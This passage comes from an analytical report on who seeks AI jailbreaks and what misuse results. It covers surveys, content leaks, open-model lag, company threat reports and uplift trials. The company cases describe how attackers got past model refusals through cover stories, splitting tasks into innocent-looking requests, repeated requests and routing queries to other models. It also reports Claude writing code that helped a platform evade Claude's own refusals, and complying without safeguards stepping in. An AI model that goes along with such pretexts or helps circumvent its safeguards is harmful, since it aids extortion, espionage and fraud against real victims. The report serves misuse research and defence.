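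Just over half of these people gave each of three reasons: entertainment, exploring the chatbot's limits and getting specific information. Many gave more than one. The survey counted any attempt, including rewording a harmless question. One participant wanted help with a gory scene for a book they were writing. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of this behaviour better than "jailbreaking". They didn't ask about crime, and a criminal could have chosen "specific information", so the survey doesn't show what share of jailbreakers are criminals.

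Sexual requests are easier to count. *WildChat* (2024), an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, reports that software flagged 10.46% of users' messages as toxic. According to one of the two tools, 88.51% of the toxic messages were sexual. Sexual messages were therefore at most about 9% of the total, and other collections of chatbot conversations had lower rates of toxic messages. The tools were built to detect offensive content and would miss a polite request for a phishing email, so the 88.51% is a share of offensive messages, not of all misuse.

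Conversation logs are better evidence of what people do than public posts, which give a different impression. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities for AI companions, found that sexual role-play was the main subject of fewer than 8% of posts about relationships with chatbots. Companionship and romance were each about six times as common. But some of these communities ban explicit material, and people may not want to discuss their sex lives with strangers.

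Some people look for jailbreaks because a filter blocks something fairly innocent. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) quotes a user of Character.AI, a popular role-play service, who complained that its filter blocked even cuddling and kissing, though other users had explicit conversations there anyway. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) collected 609 prompts from a Korean online community whose members posted their attempts to push a social chatbot past its limits. The paper describes people testing the chatbot, playing games with it or trying to start sexual conversations, and neither they nor the Character.AI users needed a criminal seller.

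### Adult content, fake nudes and child abuse material

In April 2026, the user database of MyLovely.AI, a site where people create AI girlfriends and generate explicit images, appeared on a dark-web forum. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026) reports 106,362 registered users. That is about 26 times as many as the criminal chatbot service in the Positive Technologies study had, and more than five times the number on the alleged WormGPT list. It is still small for its kind, since the Muah.AI leak contained about 18 times as many addresses.

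These registrations are not evidence of misuse. An adult who asks for explicit pictures of an invented adult is using the site as intended, doesn't have to get around any refusal and, in many countries, is breaking no law. The leak contained about 113,000 explicit prompts, or roughly one per account, so many of the people who registered may have done very little. It also included subscription levels, but Malwarebytes doesn't say how many people paid. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 183 accounts on Muah.AI's Discord server that said they had paid for a membership, and it treats 183 as a minimum. The server had over 14,000 active users.

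The leak shows that demand for sexual content is much larger than demand for criminal chatbots. If mainstream models refuse to provide it, some people who want it will try a jailbreak, and a developer's count of jailbreak attempts will include many of theirs. Help Net Security's *113,000 explicit prompts from AI girlfriend platform exposed* adds that the leaked data seems to include moderation reports. Those reports would be a better guide to misuse than the number of accounts.

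Fake nudes of real people and child abuse material are different because they harm people who never agreed to take part. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined communities that make and trade fake intimate images. Of 391 named users, 172 posted images, and 71 of those had first taken part in some other way. Some began making images after contact with users who taught the methods. Many requests for images went unanswered, and the researchers suggest that this may push people to learn to make them or to pay for an app that does. The figures leave out anonymous posters, so they don't show the total number of people involved.

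Leaks from image services reveal more about the material than about the users. OECD's *Exposed AI Deepfake Database Raises Human Rights Concerns* (2025) describes an unsecured database of more than 90,000 explicit images from the South Korean service GenNomis. These included fake images of celebrities and depictions of minors, but the summary doesn't give a count for either. The AI Incident Database describes a leak from Secret Desires, an erotic chatbot whose users had used photos of women who weren't famous, including at least one school yearbook photo.

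Mainstream products attract this demand too. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Harmful Deepfakes, Prompting Investigations and Institutional Withdrawals* (2026) reports that people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Many leaked prompts from Muah.AI described child exploitation. Its operators banned such material and began removing it, but *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found users looking for ways around the ban. None of these sources gives the share of users who sought abuse material, so the size of this group remains unknown.

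### How long a blocked user has to wait

If a developer blocks someone from using its best model, they can wait for an equally good open model, which they can download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates how long that wait is for hacking ability by comparing open models with closed ones. The best open model tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, it matched closed models that were four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

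Refusals hardly slowed the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got an answer by repeating the request a few times. AISI also warns that the gap could change, because the tests can't show how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

Other estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 comparable to a four-month-old closed model on hacking, but put it about six months behind overall. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of about six months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. The newest comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), measured general ability and put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind on 3 December.

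Only someone who needs the best hacking ability available has to wait four to seven months. Someone who wants a phishing email or an explicit story can already get it from an open model, so displacement is likely to be high for those requests. Someone who wants to run the model at home may wait longer, because the best open models need expensive hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. Small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters are the most common uncensored models, making up 41% of the 10a Labs count.

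Professionals can rent the hardware, and open models are already good enough for some serious attacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

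## What AI companies find when they investigate abusive accounts

In the cases that AI companies publish, the most damaging attackers mostly used ordinary, stolen or resold accounts and made their requests look like legitimate work. The companies haven't reported that any of these attackers bought a jailbreak. A company's investigators can read what an attacker typed, which forum posts and customer lists rarely show. But the company chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders usually can't check them.

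### How a case begins and ends

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the team that investigates misuse of Claude gets leads from automated detection, the staff who enforce the company's rules, partners who share intelligence, and public information.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which a misuse classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. After the block, investigators looked further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform sent their requests through US servers and used a service that stores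 no record of conversations.

Other cases start with a tip. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a Russian-speaking user who was writing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Investigators also recognise infrastructure from earlier cases. They linked the operator of one reseller account to a group of fake accounts they had already banned because both used the same internet connections.

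Investigators rely heavily on attackers' mistakes to work out who is behind an account. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) links several ChatGPT accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. In another case, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) on phishing reports that someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address also used to send phishing messages. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese hacking group as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Careful attackers leave fewer of these clues, so the people companies can name are probably more careless than attackers in general.

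A ban often doesn't end the activity. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days under new identities. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on local models and doesn't need Claude.

### Four attackers who used Claude

The first two cases in the table come from Anthropic's August 2025 threat report, the third from its November 2025 report on an espionage campaign, and the fourth from the September 2026 report.

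| Case | Skill | Access | What Claude did | Victims | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion | High, according to Anthropic | Claude Code, with a cover story about authorised security testing | Broke into networks, chose what to steal, set ransom amounts and wrote the demands | At least 17 organisations | Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted authorities |
| Ransomware seller | Low | Apparently an ordinary account | Wrote the encryption and the code for avoiding detection | None reported | Anthropic banned the account and alerted partners |
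| State-backed espionage | High | Claude Code, with a false claim to work for a security company | Did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work | About 30 targets, a few of them breached | Anthropic banned accounts over ten days and told the victims |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Mixed | Their own access, then keys stolen from victims | Did nearly all the work in at least one theft | No total, but one breach exposed data from about 200 organisations | Anthropic banned the accounts and told victims and authorities |

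The data extortionist threatened to publish stolen files unless the victims paid, and some demands exceeded $500,000. The victims included hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. The attacker kept a file of standing instructions for Claude that described the work as security testing under official support contracts. This cover story was technically a jailbreak, since it got Claude to help with something it should have refused. But writing such a story takes no special knowledge, so the attacker had little reason to buy one.

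The UK-based ransomware seller advertised the malware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that this person could not have written or repaired its main parts without Claude. This makes the case one of the best counterexamples to the forum evidence that AI mostly helps people who can already program, although Anthropic had to judge the seller's skill from chatbot conversations.

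The seller's customers bought finished malware and never had to deal with a model, a jailbreak or a refusal. Like buyers of AI-made nudes, they wouldn't show up in a count of people shopping for jailbreaks. It isn't clear how much they gained, because criminals were selling ready-made ransomware long before ChatGPT.

The espionage group, which Anthropic linked to the Chinese state with high confidence, split its attacks into small tasks that each looked innocent. People stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude made mistakes, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic didn't explain how the group got its accounts, but the group may have bought access from a reseller, since Claude isn't available in China.

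### The best-documented criminal case of 2026

ShinyHunters is a loose criminal collective that steals companies' data and demands money to keep it private. Anthropic found several operators it suspects are affiliates. They used different tools but followed much the same plan: find a working login, take as much data as possible, then extort the company or sell the data.

One French-speaking operator, known as frkoo among other names, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The operator used ten rented servers for this, which sent anything useful to a Telegram group. The operator also ran a shop for stolen payment cards at a web address that imitated the French national police.

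Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also used AI agents to do nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens covering over 40 companies, which took about 34 hours. In a separate break-in, the attackers used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

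The operators often didn't understand the systems they were in. They gave Claude a general goal, such as finding customer data, and let it look around, write programs and try again until it succeeded. When they found a victim's AI keys, they used them for further attacks, and one stolen key lasted about three weeks.

Cases like this support the claim that one person with AI can now do work that used to take a team. Anthropic goes further and concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but many of these people could already set up servers, manage several AI agents and sell stolen data. frkoo was careless enough to expose a server address and several passwords, yet still ran a fairly complicated operation. The cases also include no comparison with what the same people would have achieved using other tools.

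Anthropic's largest published sample also suggests that attackers need some ability, though perhaps of a different kind. The sample covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. It says that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones more in how well they organise the AI's work than in their technical skill.

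### What attackers used in place of a bought jailbreak

False pretexts are common across companies. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes attackers who posed as students to get answers that Gemini would otherwise have refused. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that by May 2026 attackers were also telling the model to act as a security expert.

Attackers can also split a harmful task into requests that look harmless. The Russian-speaking criminals in OpenAI's case couldn't get ChatGPT to write malware when they asked directly, so they requested ordinary components and put them together. Anthropic reports that an Iranian attacker used a similar method, with free accounts, to build spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less well when the attacker spread the work over many small sessions. An attacker who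 can do this with free accounts has little reason to pay for a jailbreak.

Some abusers don't need to disguise their requests, because the requests look ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages with fewer signs that the writer wasn't a native speaker. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to pose as more than 4,700 people on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 each. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that investigators sampled.

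### What they did buy

Several of these users did buy access. The dating studio bought it from Chinese resellers, and the virologists were customers of a covert platform. Another reseller account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used it to write a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Claude helped because the proposal was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone make one more dangerous.

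Others stole their access. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to attack European political parties and media for a month. The activist tried 42 targets, got into at least 14 and built a searchable site for exposing people connected to a political movement. A financially motivated Russian-speaking attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says all failed.

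The chikungunya platform came closest to selling a way around refusals. After the bans in May, its developer changed it to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. An automated test checked that none of these questions reached Claude. Customers could therefore get an answer without writing a jailbreak or choosing another model themselves. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm, and most of the research it found at institutions linked to adversarial states was ordinary. A search covering 30 days found about 35 research projects, only some of which had notable potential for misuse.

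The most serious users seem to be largely missing from the market for jailbreak prompts and criminal chatbots, but some of them buy or steal access to the best ordinary models. A cheap subscription to a new WormGPT would probably have given almost everyone in these cases a worse model than the one they already used.

### How far the absence of purchases can be trusted

The cases are good evidence that capable attackers don't need to buy a jailbreak. Three companies found that spies, criminals and political activists got useful help by using cover stories or making requests that looked harmless. These methods probably also worked for people the companies didn't catch.

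These findings are weaker evidence that such attackers never buy a jailbreak. A developer can't tell a bought prompt from one the user wrote unless it has seen the text before. Its records also wouldn't identify people who paid for a wrapper or an uncensored model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that attackers increasingly use several models, so they could use ChatGPT for ordinary tasks and a paid service for requests ChatGPT refuses.

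Some buyers may also be exceptions, such as anyone who bought Trim's Claude-based attack tool, or the forum user who claimed to have paid $500 for a vetted account. A handful of buyers like these could matter a lot even if they never appear in a company's report.

Demand could also change as models get better protected. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. It partly credits its safeguards for this. But Fable 5 was available for less than three months of that period, and some misuse may have gone undetected. If simple cover stories don't work on the newest models, professionals will have more reason to pay for a jailbreak or a vetted account than they did in 2025.

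### The numbers companies publish

The companies publish few totals that would show how common these cases are. Anthropic's 832 banned accounts are a subset of its bans, chosen because investigators had enough detail to study the attackers' techniques. This selection favours people who used Claude a lot over those who asked one question. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, but a network can have a few accounts or many.

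Account totals are also poor estimates of how many people are involved. The orthopoxvirus reseller had one account and over a dozen customers. But a company could also ban thousands of accounts in a month and stop only one customer. Anthropic says that operators linked to Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in one group alone to collect Claude's answers for training Alibaba's own models.

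In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist of Google says that attackers' operations have benefited from AI too. The published counts don't support a claim this broad. It may well be true of the groups Google watches, but it is still an assumption about all attackers, including those who only use a chatbot to translate an email.

### The dispute over the reports

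Critics were most sceptical of the November 2025 espionage report. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Other security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (internet addresses, file names and similar traces that let defenders look for the same attacker in their own systems), so outsiders had to take most of the report on trust. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people to get open models regulated out of existence.

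AI companies benefit from these reports. Catching spies makes a company look vigilant and its model look powerful. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) uses the company's findings about autonomous attacks to promote its security product. Anthropic's 2026 report accuses several Chinese competitors of copying Anthropic's models, and argues for access controls that the company already favours. These benefits give the companies a reason to choose dramatic cases, but that doesn't make the findings false.

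Anthropic agrees with its critics that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and says it picked the most notable and novel ones. It argues that developers have a responsibility to disclose misuse and that publishing helps other companies and governments recognise it. For the biology cases, it withheld the names of countries, institutions and techniques because identifying working scientists could expose them to harm. That is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the research was as worrying as Anthropic thinks.

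The 2026 report addresses some of the earlier complaints. It includes indicators for several cases, such as the dating studio's web addresses and app names, and readers can compare parts of it with other companies' work. In July 2026, Microsoft described a method of attacking guests through hotel wifi, which Anthropic then linked to a Russian espionage group that used Claude. OpenAI's phishing case likewise overlapped with public reporting by the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. Such agreement is good evidence that the attackers exist, but weaker evidence of how much the AI did.

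The 2026 report is also more believable because it admits failures that a company trying only to look vigilant would probably have left out. Claude wrote much of the code that helped the biology platform avoid Claude's own refusals. In a case involving Chinese state security, Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening.

It is harder to settle how autonomous these attacks are, partly because "autonomous" can mean different things. Claude might do 90% of the steps in an attack while a person makes every decision that matters. Anthropic now acknowledges that people still choose most targets, review the results and decide how to make money, and that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Other companies also report more automation. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, attackers are increasingly moving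 from simple prompts to groups of AI agents. ITPro describes attackers who used agents to take over a cloud system and steal login details on a mass scale in under six hours. The 2025 claims now look more plausible, but later attacks can't confirm the figure of 80 to 90 percent.

The reports give less detail about how long attackers went unnoticed. OpenAI banned a network of accounts very likely run from around a Cambodian city known for scam compounds, where some of the workers may themselves be trafficking victims. A reader commenting on *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (Schneier, 2026) asked how long the network had been using ChatGPT before OpenAI stopped it. The same question applies to most of these cases. The activist's month of activity and the three weeks of activity on a ShinyHunters victim's key suggest that a serious attacker can get a lot done before being stopped.

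## What experiments show about how much a jailbroken model helps

Company investigations show what attackers did with AI, but not what they would have managed without it. Randomised trials can measure that difference. In the largest trials, AI models from 2025 gave beginners modest and uncertain help with hacking and laboratory work. Those results probably understate what a successful jailbreak is worth now, because newer models can do much of the hacking themselves, and jailbreaking the best ones lowers their quality only a little.

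### How a trial measures uplift

Researchers give people of known skill the same task. They randomly assign some of them to use AI models and the rest to use only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise similar, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI. If 30% succeed with a model and 20% without one, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or 1.5 times. These two measures can give very different impressions. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the success rate, but it is only 2 percentage points, and 97% of people still fail.

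Such trials are expensive, so they tend to be small, and a small trial can easily miss a real effect. The tasks usually leave out much of a real attack, such as choosing a victim or obtaining materials. The models are often out of date by the time the results appear.

The comparison group is also a poor fit for questions about jailbreaks, because it normally has no AI, whereas someone whom Claude refuses can download an uncensored model. Comparing AI with no AI therefore overstates what a jailbreak adds. The trials below also used ordinary models rather than jailbroken ones, in one case without misuse classifiers.

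### Hacking

The main hacking trial is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people tried three simulated end-to-end attacks. Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

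Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, so the models may have helped them more with starting than with finishing.

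Half of the people with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages. A working jailbreak would have saved them some time, but it probably wouldn't have enabled many of them to complete the harder attacks, because the 2025 models had other weaknesses.

Four of the same researchers later gave the challenges to Claude Code, running on the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and they stepped in only when a program got stuck.

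Between the studies, the models improved, and the follow-up used an agent, which runs commands itself, instead of a chatbot, which has to explain to a beginner what to type. The follow-up can't separate the effects of these two changes, and it had no comparison group. One model also saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target, so the cost figure may be slightly too low. But a beginner who can install Claude Code seems very unlikely to still need eight hours.

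Researchers have also studied reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. Hackers use this skill to find flaws, and defenders use it to analyse malware. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque (2026) describes an experiment that recorded 109 hours of work by 24 experts and 24 novices. AI doubled the rate at which novices came to understand the software, bringing them up to the experts' level, but it gave experts almost no benefit. EURECOM's summary of the same research, *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), adds that AI was least useful for spotting security flaws, because its false alarms wasted people's time and made them trust it less.

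### Phishing

AI-written phishing can now match the work of human experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) sent emails to 101 people in four groups and counted how many clicked a link. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click. Emails that human experts wrote for each recipient got 54%, and so did emails written by an AI that researched the recipients without human help. When a person could correct the AI's work, 56% clicked.

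Each group had about 25 people, so a result of 54% is consistent with a true rate of roughly 35% to 73%. The trial can't show that the AI and expert emails were equally effective, but both did clearly better than the ordinary emails. The AI result is a large change from 2023, when people spotted phishing emails from criminal chatbot services more easily than older phishing emails.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had people judge emails but did not count clicks. Participants rated AI-written emails 4.17 for realism on average, compared with 3.77 for the phishing emails that a second group saw. The more personal an AI-written email seemed, the less suspicious people found it.

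Neither study tested attackers of different skill levels. But if AI does as well as an expert, a novice gains much better emails, while an expert mainly saves time. Neither study measured money lost, which also depends on whether the fraudster can keep the victim's trust after the click and get the money out.

### Laboratory biology

For biology, the strongest evidence comes from a trial in which people did the physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with misuse classifiers switched off.

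Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result doesn't prove that AI was useless.

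The detailed results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI could have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it, but a tenfold increase is very unlikely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

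People who used the models more did not do better on the one task with enough successes to check. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Better models can therefore remove one reason beginners failed, but beginners would still need hands-on practice.

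AI helped far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat those experts on three. This comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

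The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the user sometimes limited performance. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information, so few of them would have had a reason to buy a jailbreak in 2025.

Someone trying to make a biological weapon would need both kinds of skill. The gap between the two trials suggests that AI had made it much easier to know what to do, but had helped less with doing it. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

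### Whether novices or experts gain more

Hughes and colleagues concluded from criminal forums that AI mostly helps people who can already program. The trials tend to suggest the opposite, though only some of them compare people with different skill levels.

| Study | Sample | Main result | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people | Completion of the easiest attack rose by 18 points for novices and 5 for technical users | Novices, but the difference is uncertain |
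| Basque | 48 people | Novices understood software twice as fast; experts barely improved | Novices |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people | 5.2% completed the main tasks with AI and 6.6% without | Tested only novices |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 people | AI made answers 4.16 times as accurate | Tested only novices |

Results from a hacking competition are more mixed. In NeuroGrid, 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams spent three days on 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained the most when measured by how much work they got done. Both findings can be true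 because the best human teams already solve most challenges, so AI can't raise their score much but can make them a lot faster. The teams also chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have been better to begin with.

The forum evidence and the trials may measure different things. A trial gives a novice a clear goal, a working model and a reason to keep going, whereas a novice criminal has to choose a target, notice when the model is wrong and turn a break-in into money. AI could help a lot with the technical step and most beginners could still make no money. Agents weaken the forum evidence more directly, because much of it comes from people who pasted code from a chatbot and couldn't fix it when it failed. An agent can run the code, read the error and try again.

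### What a jailbreak costs in quality

A jailbroken model may answer a question and get it wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how often this happens. It is hard to do with truly dangerous questions, since only an expert can tell whether the answer to one is any good, so they trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

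(B − J) / B

where B is the share of questions that the model answers correctly before anyone teaches it to refuse, and J is the share of correct answers among those the jailbroken model gives. Leaving out refusals keeps the quality of the answers separate from how often the jailbreak works.

One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 normally got 94% of school mathematics problems right. The most damaging of the eight jailbreaks, which used a second AI to keep rewriting the request until the model complied, cut that to about 8%, a relative loss of 91%. The largest loss in any test was 92%. Other methods, including the kind of further training that produces uncensored models, barely reduced accuracy. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict the quality of the answers, and larger models fared no better than small ones.

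Newer models keep most of their ability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers, on five Claude models, using five tests of biology and other science questions. On average, the small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, with no limit on its thinking time, lost only 7.7%. The strongest jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by just 2%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

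Some of the improvement comes from the method, because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might. But the same method produced a much larger loss in Haiku, so the method alone doesn't explain the difference between the models. One reason for the difference is that many of the jailbreaks disguise the text, which weaker models have trouble reading. Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic, which would look safer if jailbreaks ruined the answers, so their result goes against their employer's interest.

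The loss was larger on questions that take more reasoning. In a preliminary test where it had to act as an agent, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average. Hacking increasingly depends on agents, so jailbreaking may noticeably weaken a hacking assistant even when it doesn't noticeably weaken a chatbot.

Customers of cheap wrappers probably lose more answer quality than skilled jailbreakers do. Zhu and colleagues found that longer jailbreaks reduced answer quality more, and some wrappers attach a long hidden prompt to a second-rate model. This may partly explain why Lin and colleagues got so much broken malware from the 2023 services, though models at that time also wrote poor code.

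### What the best models can do in late 2026

AI models' hacking ability has risen quickly since the trials. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Lyptus Research applied this method to hacking with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and reached about three hours with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. AISI, which requires success 80% of the time, estimated in February 2026 that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At those rates, a model one year newer can handle tasks four to six times as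 long.

Two models then beat the trend. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could do any of these tasks before April 2025. It also completed a simulated takeover of a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, a job that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed the takeover in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved.

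Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Most of those tests measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI saw less evidence of a leap in finding new flaws. Companies reported many more new flaws that spring, but they were also spending much more to look for them. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

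AISI's early simulations had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success in them didn't show that a model could break into a well-protected network. AISI's hardest simulation, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but on 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both of OpenAI's newest models had solved it in every completed run, without human help.

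AISI ran that test with the models' hacking safeguards disabled, so the result estimates what someone could get from a perfect jailbreak, not what the public versions will do for an ordinary customer. It is also better evidence of a jailbreak's value than the 2025 trials, because the models in those trials mostly couldn't finish the job even when they didn't refuse.

Biology has no equally recent trial with human participants. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, tests agents on 100 routine problems in interpreting raw laboratory data. It reports progress from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and remaining weaknesses. The results are relevant to the mistakes that held back Hong and colleagues' participants, but a benchmark can't show whether a beginner would now succeed in the lab.

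### What the jailbreak adds to a free model

On AISI's short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, one of the two models that solved RAND's challenges. Someone with GLM-5.2 could therefore probably solve many of RAND's challenges without a jailbreak. It would also be cheaper, since AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

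A jailbreak is therefore worth most for tasks that only the newest closed models can do, such as breaking into a network as well protected as Zero Energy. Those tasks matter more to professional criminals and state-backed groups than to someone sending phishing emails. AISI's comparison covers only hacking, so it doesn't show how much less help a person trying to make a biological weapon would get from an open model than from a jailbroken closed one.

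## Estimating the number of attackers and what deters them

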